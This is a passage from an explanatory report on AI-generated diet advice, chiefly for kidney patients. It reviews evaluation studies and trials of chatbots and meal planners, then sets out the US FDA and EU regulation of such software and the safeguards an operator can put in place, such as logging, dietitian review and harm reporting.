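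The experts often disagreed. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same plan the same score and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated, was 0.29 for common diseases and 0.12 for six complex cases in which the patient's diseases required conflicting diets. The researchers argue that this noise affected every system alike, so the ranking holds. That is reasonable for averages, but a doctor can't learn much from such inconsistent ratings about whether a particular plan is safe. Med-Diet's template also required a section on safety precautions, which may have made its plans look more thorough regardless of what they recommended.

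In the complex cases, Med-Diet's lead over DeepSeek-R1 shrank to 3.94 against 3.69 and was not statistically significant. A system built on guidelines ought to help these patients most, because Göz and colleagues found that even good models sometimes resolve a conflict wrongly for them.

Two nutritionists also planned diets for nine of the patients, once on their own and once by correcting Med-Diet's drafts. With the drafts, their median time fell from 17.5 to 13 minutes, and experts rated the plans higher for accuracy (3.96 against 3.19). Safety rose only from 3.43 to 3.67, which could be chance. The two rounds were a week apart, so the nutritionists may have remembered some of the patients. This experiment is still more informative than ranking chatbots, because it tests the tool the way a clinic would use it. A better test would be to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the nutritionists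 catch.

### AI answers against dietitians' answers

In September 2024, Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson gave GPT-4o 100 questions that dietitians had already answered on public websites (*Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, 2026). Practising dietitians then rated both sets of answers. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for quality and 4.62 for empathy, while the dietitians' answers averaged 2.56 and 3.21.

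Four people rated only GPT-4o's answers and four others rated only the dietitians', so GPT-4o's large lead may be partly due to the dietitians' raters being stricter. The dietitians had also written for a general audience, without expecting their answers to be graded. Their colleagues rated only 3 of their 100 answers "good" or better, which is hard to believe as a measure of professional competence.

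The quality score combined clinical accuracy with clarity, and the raters did not list factual errors, so a polished answer with one dangerous sentence could score well. The study is good evidence that dietitians like GPT-4o's answers, but weak evidence that its advice was safer.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, asked raters to look specifically for unsafe answers. In May 2026 they asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 Thinking, 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, worded as members of the public would ask them and with no request for warnings or detail. Five raters with clinical nutrition training judged 47 of the 290 answers potentially unsafe. DeepSeek had the fewest, with 6 of 58, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, had the most, with 14. ChatGPT had 7.

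All 47 unsafe answers were to the same 14 questions, on subjects such as seaweed as a source of iodine, vitamin B12, pregnancy and kidney disease. The five chatbots gave 70 answers to those questions, so about two-thirds were unsafe. None of the 220 answers to the other 44 questions were unsafe, so a study without those 14 questions would have found all five chatbots safe. Many of the unsafe answers contained correct general information but left out a warning or mentioned an unreliable alternative to a supplement.

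### CHART and TRIPOD-LLM

Readers can judge such studies only if the researchers report exactly what they did. CHART (the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool), a 2025 checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, covers which model the researchers used, how they accessed it, when they ran the queries, what prompts they used, what counted as a correct answer, and how they graded the replies. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, extends an older checklist for medical prediction models to language models. It applies to a wider range of studies than CHART, including those that build or fine-tune a model.

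A study can follow reporting guidelines and still have weaknesses. The cirrhosis team followed CHART and consulted TRIPOD-LLM, but could not tell which model versions had answered because the free websites don't show this. The team also settled the detailed scoring rules after the chatbots had answered, and its three reviewers had helped to write the cases and the checklist. Both could bias the scores, and readers can take them into account only because the paper reports them.

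Results depend heavily on the model version. *Investigating the Ability of Large Language Models to Analyze Recipes for Diabetes* (Venkataramanan, Luthra and colleagues, 2026) was posted in September, but the models it tested include ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral 7B, which are years old. The paper's table also contains figures that cannot all be correct. The table lists 74% accuracy for a model that finds 49% of the suitable recipes and is right half the time when it calls a recipe suitable. Half of the recipes are suitable for diabetes, so that model's accuracy should be about 50%.

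### Recognising a dish and getting the advice wrong

*OmniFood-Bench* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can advise people from a photograph of their food. The benchmark has 1,208 photos of raw produce and of home-made, restaurant and packaged food, and the researchers ran the commercial models on 496 of them. The models had to identify the ingredients and cooking method, estimate weights and nutrients, and advise a person with a given condition to eat the food normally, limit it or avoid it.

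| Model | Cooking method correct, home-made dishes | Average error in portion weight, home-made dishes | Kidney disease advice correct | Diabetes advice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 61% | 41% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 75% | 39% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 52% | 37% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72% | 56% | 43% | 28% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 66% | 64% | 31% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 73% | 68% | 46% | 30% |

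The best kidney score, 46%, is poor, since random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time. A small model from 2024 got that score, beating GPT-5.1, which suggests that the scores don't mainly reflect medical knowledge.

A model can recognise a food and still give bad advice about it. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly identified a plate of sweet and sour pork and estimated about 30 g of carbohydrate from the visible batter and fruit. The dish had over 80 g because its transparent glaze was full of sugar. GPT-5.1 advised a person with diabetes to limit the dish, when the correct advice was to avoid it.

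To give diet advice from a photo, a model must identify the ingredients, judge the amounts, work out the nutrients and apply the patient's limits. If it gets each step right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). This is a rough illustration, since some errors are too small to change the advice. A model can also get the earlier steps right and fail at the last. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly estimated that a burger was high in fat but did not tell someone with high blood fats to avoid it.

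A photo of the man's soup would show lentils and tomatoes, but not whether he had used 5 g of salt or half that, or whether he had seasoned the soup with potassium chloride. A model wouldn't lose marks on the benchmark for missing this, because Jiang and colleagues based the correct advice on grams of protein, fat and carbohydrate. Two soups that differ only in potassium would have the same correct answer in the benchmark for a kidney patient.

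### Decisions without the right reasons

*FAM-Bench* (Mao, Medisetti and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,500 questions covering 13 health conditions. The models received the text of real recipes, with ingredients and nutrition tables. In 1,500 questions, the model decides whether a dish is recommended, neutral or not recommended for someone with one or two conditions, and names the ingredients that determine the rating. In the other 1,000, it ranks four dishes.

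The researchers scored the decisions by macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the three labels, so a model can't score well by repeating one answer. A model that always replied "not recommended" would be right about 45% of the time but score only 20.7 out of 100. The eight models averaged 46.1.

The models were worse at naming the ingredients behind the decision, with an average F1 of 30.3. This rose to 52.3 when the prompt listed helpful and harmful foods for each condition, while instructions to reason step by step made no difference on their own. The models evidently lacked some of the dietary knowledge, which supports using retrieval. But the researchers had derived the correct answers from the same food lists, so some of the gain comes from giving the models the information used to mark their answers.

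The models did worse when given a photo and the dish's title instead of the recipe, and adding a photo to the recipe hardly helped. Only 43.1% of the foods that made a dish unsuitable were visible in its photo.

Some of the low scores reflect the benchmark's rules. The sodium rule compares a single serving with the daily limit, which is 2,000 mg for kidney disease. A bowl of soup with 1,900 mg would pass, though it has almost four times as much sodium as the man's original recipe. A model that sensibly rejected the soup could be marked wrong. In 300 of the ranking questions, none of the four dishes broke a rule, and the correct order depended on a health score the models never saw. All the models scored close to chance on these questions.

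Student volunteers who answered 97 of the suitability questions had a macro-F1 of 41.3, compared with 48.6 for the models. The students recommended 26.5% of the unsuitable dishes and the models 14.2%, so a model could be better than a patient's own guess but still too unreliable for the patient to trust.

### Why newer models do better on written cases

These scores seem to contradict the results from written cases. GPT-6.1 Sol met 90% of Göz and colleagues' checklist for patients with several diseases, and ChatGPT made no major errors on cirrhosis. The tests differ in at least three ways:

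- Information: a written case states the diagnoses, weight and often the laboratory values, while a model that works from a photo has to guess what is in the food.
- Correct answers: a checklist gives credit for each sound piece of advice. A benchmark with three labels marks the whole answer wrong if the model draws the line between "limit" and "avoid" in a different place from the researchers.
- Models: OmniFood-Bench used models from 2025 and earlier. FAM-Bench included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers turned off their extended reasoning.

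Hruška, Jílková and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling*, had ten experts rate the 2025 and 2026 versions of five chatbot families on the same four invented patients. Most families improved, ChatGPT and DeepSeek the most. The advice was still weakest at accounting for individual needs, and all the chatbots tended to assume a Western diet. Newer models would probably also do better on the photo benchmarks, but no model can tell from a photo how much salt a soup contains.

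### The seven-week trial

The finding in *When LLMs Can't Help* that language-model features had little effect came from a randomised trial, published in November 2025. The researchers recruited people through social media, flyers and direct contact, and 81 of the 87 who started completed the seven weeks in May and June 2024. All of them recorded their meals in the MyFitnessPal app and used a chatbot on Telegram. Chance decided which version they received:

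- 26 people had a chatbot that ran on rules and used fixed templates to summarise their food diary.
- 27 had the same chatbot, but Llama 3 8B, a small language model, reworded its messages.
- 28 had the reworded messages and could also ask for counselling. A fine-tuned Llama 3 restated the person's problem, offered comfort and suggested a next step.

The researchers measured how far people were from their daily goals for energy and five nutrients, how they felt (from a weekly questionnaire) and how much they used the chatbot. These are the average distances from the goals for energy and sodium:

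| Version | Energy, week 1 | Energy, week 7 | Sodium, week 1 | Sodium, week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 22.0% | 21.3% | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| Reworded messages | 25.4% | 24.3% | 52.0% | 61.1% |
| Reworded messages and counselling | 26.7% | 23.4% | 57.8% | 50.3% |

The counselling group improved the most on both, but it also started the furthest from its goals, and neither difference was statistically significant. Of the 33 comparisons between pairs of groups across all the measures, two reached the usual 5% threshold, one for carbohydrate and one for the number of days on which people used the chatbot. With that many comparisons, one or two would reach the threshold by chance even if the features did nothing, so the researchers were right not to count these as a benefit. Mood did not improve reliably either. In all three groups, people sent fewer than half as many messages in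 the last week as in the first.

The features had done well in earlier tests. Twenty people preferred the reworded messages to the originals about 65% of the time and found them more natural 72% of the time. People can evidently prefer a text that doesn't change what they eat, which is a reason for caution about every study of expert ratings.

The trial doesn't rule out that language models can help. With about 27 people per group, it could reliably detect only large effects, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. It used Llama 3 8B, which is far weaker than current models, and much of the counselling was generic because it did not draw on the person's food diary. Users also wanted meal suggestions, which the researchers had left out for safety. A tool that recommends specific meals might have a larger effect on diets, good or bad.

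### Trials with health outcomes

A diabetes prevention trial provides much stronger evidence, and in it an automated programme matched human coaches. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, followed adults with prediabetes for a year. According to HealthDay's *AI Diabetes Prevention Program Yields Similar Results as Human Led Program*, to meet the trial's goal participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 6.5% throughout. They also had to either lose at least 5% of their weight, lose 4% and also exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

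The two groups' success rates matched when the researchers counted everyone they had referred. Assuming nobody reached the goal without starting a programme, about 34% of those who started the app succeeded, compared with 39% of those who started with a coach. More people started the app, which made up for its lower success rate.

This success is weak evidence about chatbots. According to Jennings (2025), in *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching*, the trial began in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT existed. It tested an app, paired with a Bluetooth scale, that learned which notifications to send (ConscienHealth, *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?*, 2025). In a follow-up covered in EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*, patients still valued human contact.

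Trials of chatbots have had more modest results. Zhang and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 19 trials in which chatbots led to small or moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. AI chatbots increased fruit and vegetable intake more than scripted ones did, an outcome the seven-week trial did not measure. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a September 2026 review, reports that most chatbot studies in obesity are small, short or not randomised.

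Better trials are on the way. One on the AEA RCT Registry is expected to enrol about 780 participants. All will use the same food-tracking app, but only half will receive personalised advice from an OpenAI model, so any difference between the groups should come from the advice. Another, listed by Syfrah (2026), compares weight loss over eight weeks on diet plans from ChatGPT, a dietitian, or a dietitian who uses ChatGPT.

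### How much evidence each use needs

The evidence a tool needs depends on what a mistake would cost and on who would catch it.

| Use | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Recipe ideas for healthy adults | Good grades from dietitians, and an audit showing that the meals contain enough food |
| First drafts for a dietitian to correct | Grades on real cases, and a test of how many planted errors dietitians catch |
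| Telling a patient whether a dish suits their disease | A benchmark for that disease that counts the nutrients that matter, with results for the most dangerous errors |
| Planning a patient's meals without supervision | A randomised trial in patients with that disease, and an audit of several hundred plans |

Expert grades support using good current models for recipe ideas, and Med-Diet's small experiment gives some support for drafts. Neither photo nor recipe benchmarks are good enough yet to support dish-by-dish advice to kidney patients, because their correct answers largely leave out potassium.

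To justify letting the tool plan the man's meals without a dietitian, researchers would need to enrol people with kidney disease, compare the tool with usual care, and test participants' blood potassium regularly. A trial could still miss rare injuries, so developers would also need to audit the plans and keep the potassium limits in code. The current evidence supports letting the tool draft his menu, as long as his dietitian checks it before he cooks.

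## Who regulates and supervises AI diet advice

Whether anyone has to check an AI-generated menu before someone cooks from it depends largely on how the developer describes its product. Medical device regulators start from the intended use, which is the purpose a company gives a product in its labels, instructions and advertising. If two companies sold the same program for adding up the potassium in a soup, one as a cooking aid and the other as a treatment tool for kidney patients, only the second would be selling a medical device.

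Regulating software by the company's claims is practical, because a regulator can read those claims but can't foresee everything people will do with the software. This approach suits diet advice badly, though, because the danger comes from the user's condition. A man with a health condition and his healthy neighbour can install the same recipe app, and its label is the same for both.

### Wellness products in the United States

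A 2016 US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed software from the definition of a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its current interpretation of this law, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January. The guidance covers low-risk products that a company intends only for general wellness.

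A company can make two kinds of wellness claim. It can claim to help with healthy eating or weight loss without mentioning any disease. It can also name a chronic disease, if doctors generally accept that lifestyle affects it, but only to say that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease. One of the FDA's examples is a claim that software may help people live well with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes by tracking calories and helping with a healthy eating plan. A claim to treat obesity or an eating disorder is not a wellness claim.

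A product counts as low risk if it doesn't pierce the skin, isn't an implant, and doesn't involve something that could endanger people without specific controls, such as a laser or radiation. These criteria suit devices better than advice. A recipe app that told all its users to switch to potassium salt would probably meet them, although it could do some users more harm than a faulty fitness tracker.

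For products that qualify for wellness status, FDA does not intend to enforce its rules on registration, review before sale, quality control or injury reporting. It says that qualifying does not show a product is safe or effective, so a company can't present this status as an FDA endorsement.

The new text is also ambiguous in a way that matters for warnings. Its list of disqualifying features includes references to specific diseases, which, taken literally, would rule out FDA's own example about diabetes. The list follows a passage on sensors, so FDA may have meant it to apply only to them. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), expects such ambiguities to cause difficulty in practice.

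Telling people not to use something is evidently compatible with a wellness claim. In another example, FDA accepts that a glucose sensor labelled as unsuitable for people with diabetes makes a wellness claim, and excludes the sensor only because its needles pierce the skin. A developer would therefore be mistaken to delete "don't use salt substitutes if you have kidney disease", as a cautious lawyer might advise.

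### Decision support for clinicians

FDA issued a second guidance on the same day, for software that helps health professionals make decisions, and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the 2016 law, this software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, the raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of readings from a sensor.
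2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A single potassium result from the man's record meets the first condition, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor does not, so a planner that adjusted meals to those readings would be a device. Meal photos could also fail the condition, because FDA counts pictures taken for another purpose as medical images once software analyses them for a medical purpose.

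Under the third condition, the software can list or rank options but generally can't direct the user to a single one. FDA makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate. This is rarely the case for a meal, so a planner for dietitians should offer several menus.

The fourth condition takes the most work. FDA illustrates it with software that suggests treatments for kidney failure by following practice guidelines. For the man's menu, the same recommendations would mean showing his dietitian something like this:

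| What FDA recommends showing | The man's menu |
|---|---|
| Intended user and patients | Dietitians, for adults with CKD who are not on dialysis |
| Information used | eGFR of 38, potassium of 5.1 with the test date, weight, ACE inhibitor |
| Guideline, with its date or version | KDIGO, 2024 edition, for the sodium limit |
| How his facts match the guideline | Stage 3b, so the limit applies |
| Missing information | No phosphate result |
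| How the developer built and tested the software | Food tables, rules, and test results for kidney patients |

In another example, the FDA treats a tool as a device partly because the clinician can't find out which variables most influenced its recommendations. A planner that uses a language model to pick the menu would have the same problem. One that applies limits in code and keeps a log could meet the fourth condition fairly easily.

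### Four products under the US rules

A healthy-eating app for the general public is not a medical device as long as its maker promotes it only for healthy eating. It would become one if the maker advertised it as a treatment for high blood pressure. FDA also does not intend to regulate some products for people with a diagnosis, such as tools that help people with prediabetes develop better eating habits.

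A kidney-diet planner for patients is a medical device, because the exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals. Whether FDA would enforce its device rules depends on how specific the advice is. FDA says in *Step 7* of its online guide for developers that it does not intend to enforce those rules for software that coaches patients on nutrition or salt intake without suggesting a specific treatment. It does intend to oversee software that analyses a patient's own data and gives specific directives for treating a disease, which very likely includes a planner that turns a patient's blood test into a menu.

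These rules give developers a bad incentive. An app that coaches people with high blood pressure to eat less salt, without asking about their kidneys, can avoid regulation. If the developer adds eGFR and potassium results and calculates a safe menu from them, the app becomes more useful to someone with kidney disease but attracts more scrutiny. Oversight of the version with the menu is reasonable, since a specific menu can be wrong in specific ways. But that person is probably in more danger from the simpler version, which uses only blood pressure.

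The same planner sold to dietitians is not a device if it meets all four conditions. FDA's definition of a health professional doesn't name dietitians, but it should cover them because it includes allied health professionals who are licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body. The exemption depends on the user, so the developer could no longer rely on it if a clinic gave patients their own logins to generate menus at home.

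General chatbots are the least clear case, and neither guidance mentions them. A company that sells its chatbot for every purpose can argue that treating kidney disease isn't an intended use, even though kidney patients ask the chatbot every day what to eat. That argument would be weaker if the company advertised help with managing a disease. Realfood.gov sent the public to Grok for healthy-eating advice, though no regulator had reviewed Grok for the people most at risk.

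California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and operators from letting an AI system use titles or phrases that imply it has a health professional's licence. It applies to the professions in the state's health professions code, which also restricts the title "registered dietitian", so it appears to cover a chatbot that calls itself one. It does not cover dangerous advice from a chatbot that doesn't imply it is licensed.

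### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by the purpose its manufacturer gives it. Software for treating, monitoring or preventing disease is a device, while software for lifestyle and well-being is not. Unlike the United States, the EU has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. A kidney-diet planner is therefore a device whether the manufacturer sells it to patients or to dietitians.

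Software that informs treatment decisions belongs to at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A manufacturer would probably argue for IIa because a menu affects health slowly, but an assessor might disagree because a high potassium level can kill.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that need this outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed these duties. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and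 credit scoring, which does not include diet advice. The medical device rules already apply, so a kidney planner is still regulated during the delay.

The duties could also shrink before then. Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission must decide by August 2027 where AI Act requirements will no longer apply because product laws already contain equivalent ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that, under the amendments, containing high-risk AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to get an outside assessment if product law allows it to assess its own product. The maker of a kidney planner would still need an outside assessment under device law.

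| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy-eating app | Not a device | Not a device |
| Kidney-diet planner for patients | Device, and probably under active oversight | Device, with AI Act duties from August 2028 |
| The same planner for dietitians | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Device, with the same duties |
| General chatbot | Unclear, depends on the company's claims | Depends on the company's claims, but must disclose that it is AI |

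The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the amendments did not defer this duty for systems that interact directly with people. Under the Commission's guidelines, a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders. Users probably already know that they are talking to a machine, and the disclosure doesn't warn them if the system hasn't asked about relevant health conditions, such as kidney problems.

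Disclaimers may also protect companies less in the EU. When asked about the bromide case, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use. According to Paul Weiss's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a blanket clause against high-risk uses is not decisive if the company's marketing or documentation makes those uses foreseeable. A company that promotes a chatbot for managing kidney disease therefore probably could not rely on such a clause alone.

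### What dietitians want, and the case for lighter rules

The dietetic profession has mostly asked for clearer rules and more money. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and American Society for Nutrition (2026), which represent dietitians and nutrition researchers, complained in a letter to the US health department on 23 February that no consistent federal framework covers clinical decision tools that are not medical devices. The planner for dietitians is one of these tools. Nobody has settled who is liable for an error, what the clinician must document, how far they may rely on the tool, or who audits it.

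Under one proposal, developers would disclose a tool's purpose, where its data come from, how they validated it and how they monitor it, but would not have to publish source code. Its proponents warn that disclosure alone won't do much for safety unless somebody pays for monitoring and for training clinicians. They also note that US privacy rules leave it unclear whether retraining a model on patient data counts as ordinary health care or as research, so a small clinic that can't afford legal advice may keep using an outdated model.

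The two societies also asked for public insurance to pay for nutrition AI and for secure funding of NHANES, the federal survey of Americans' health and diet. They have an interest in both, since their members would use the tools and the data. The NHANES request is still a good one, because developers and auditors of diet software depend heavily on the survey.

In April, a joint task force of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and the American Society for Nutrition published practical advice for dietitians, the *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Resource Guide* (Murofushi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). In its announcement, *Academy and ASN Joint Task Force Publishes Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), the Academy tells dietitians to find out how a tool works, whether anyone has reviewed it for bias, and whether it fits professional standards. The American Society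 for Nutrition adds that they should know where its data come from and need not be AI experts. These are sensible questions to ask before buying a tool, but to catch a wrong lentil record in a particular patient's menu, the dietitian also needs the figures behind that menu.

Dietitians have a personal reason to ask for those figures. Mauldin, Pham and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* that the clinician, not the AI system, is liable for AI-assisted decisions. The two societies' letter suggests that the law is less settled. But if a dietitian may be held responsible for a menu, it is unfair to sell her a tool that doesn't show how it produced the menu.

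FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the January guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the law and held back useful tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA issued the new version without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

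The better argument for lighter rules is access. Most people never see a dietitian, and a small company may not be able to afford a medical device review. If strict rules keep a carefully designed meal planner for kidney patients off the market, patients will ask a general chatbot instead. A January 2025 commentary, *Personalized Nutrition and the Regulatory Framework*, also suggests that US rules may have to change for services to be safe and accessible, and stresses that dietitians and doctors should be part of the teams that provide them.

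This argument works well for healthy-eating apps, where errors are rarely dangerous, and for tools that a dietitian checks. It is much weaker for planners that kidney patients use alone, because there is no evidence yet that they are safe. A reasonable compromise would be a light review of the dangerous cases, which would check whether the software asks about kidney disease and medicines, whether code enforces the limits, and whether the developer has published an audit of several hundred plans for each kind of patient the software serves. General chatbots that are promoted as helping with a disease should face the same review.

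### What a responsible operator can do

An operator (the company or clinic that runs the tool) can start now by naming one person responsible for each source the tool uses. A dietitian might be responsible for the KDIGO limits and an engineer for the food table. Each of them watches for new editions, approves changes and answers questions. The other safeguards all depend on this, because an error report sent to a shared inbox may never reach anyone who can correct the rule.

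The operator also needs to log which version of the model, prompt, food table and guideline produced each menu. Many companies rent their language model from a supplier that can update it. They should use a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one, and test a new one before switching. Each kind of change calls for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or reworded prompt | The full audit, with several hundred plans for each high-risk group |
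| New guideline edition | Every limit that cites the old edition, and the menus of patients who have those limits |
| Updated food table | The nutrient totals of saved menus, to find any that now exceed a limit |
| New recipe or product | The allergen, nutrient and medicine checks for that item |

Comparing versions by their failure counts alone can mislead. Suppose the old model produced 2 dangerous menus in 300 and the new one produced 5 in 300. If both were equally likely to fail, the new model would account for at least five of the seven failures about 23% of the time (29/128), so the difference could easily be chance. The operator should still hold back the update and examine each failure, because the failures may share a fixable cause, such as the same salt substitute in all five menus.

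Makers of regulated AI devices can get the FDA to agree to some updates in advance. Mauldin and colleagues mention the FDA's guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. An operator outside device regulation could write the same kind of plan for its own use.

A dietitian should review menus for people with kidney disease, food allergies, warfarin or insulin prescriptions, or signs of an eating disorder. If a service produces 10,000 menus a week and 5% are for these people, 500 need review. Nutritionists took a median of 13 minutes to correct a Med-Diet draft. At that rate, the reviews would take about 108 hours a week, or roughly three full-time dietitians. Letting patients reuse menus that a dietitian has already approved would reduce this work considerably.

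Reviewers also get less attentive. The FDA describes automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Mauldin and colleagues cite a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 6 percentage points after they had got used to working with AI. Reviewing menus is a different skill, but an operator can check for the same problem by regularly planting known errors in the review queue.

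Finally, the operator needs a way to hear about injuries. Makers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries to FDA, usually within 30 days, but FDA doesn't enforce this for low-risk wellness products. The bromide poisoning became known only because the man's doctors wrote it up, and they never saw his chat. A diet app should have an obvious button for reporting harm, accept reports from doctors and dietitians as well as users, and keep the log of any menu that someone complains about.

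Suppose the man's next blood test shows a potassium of 5.8, and his dietitian reports it. The log shows that a food table update two weeks earlier switched his dried lentils to the record for boiled ones, so the program counted 425 mg of potassium in a bowl of soup instead of 700. The owner of the food table restores the right record, searches for every other kidney patient whose menus used the wrong record, and contacts them and their clinicians the same day.
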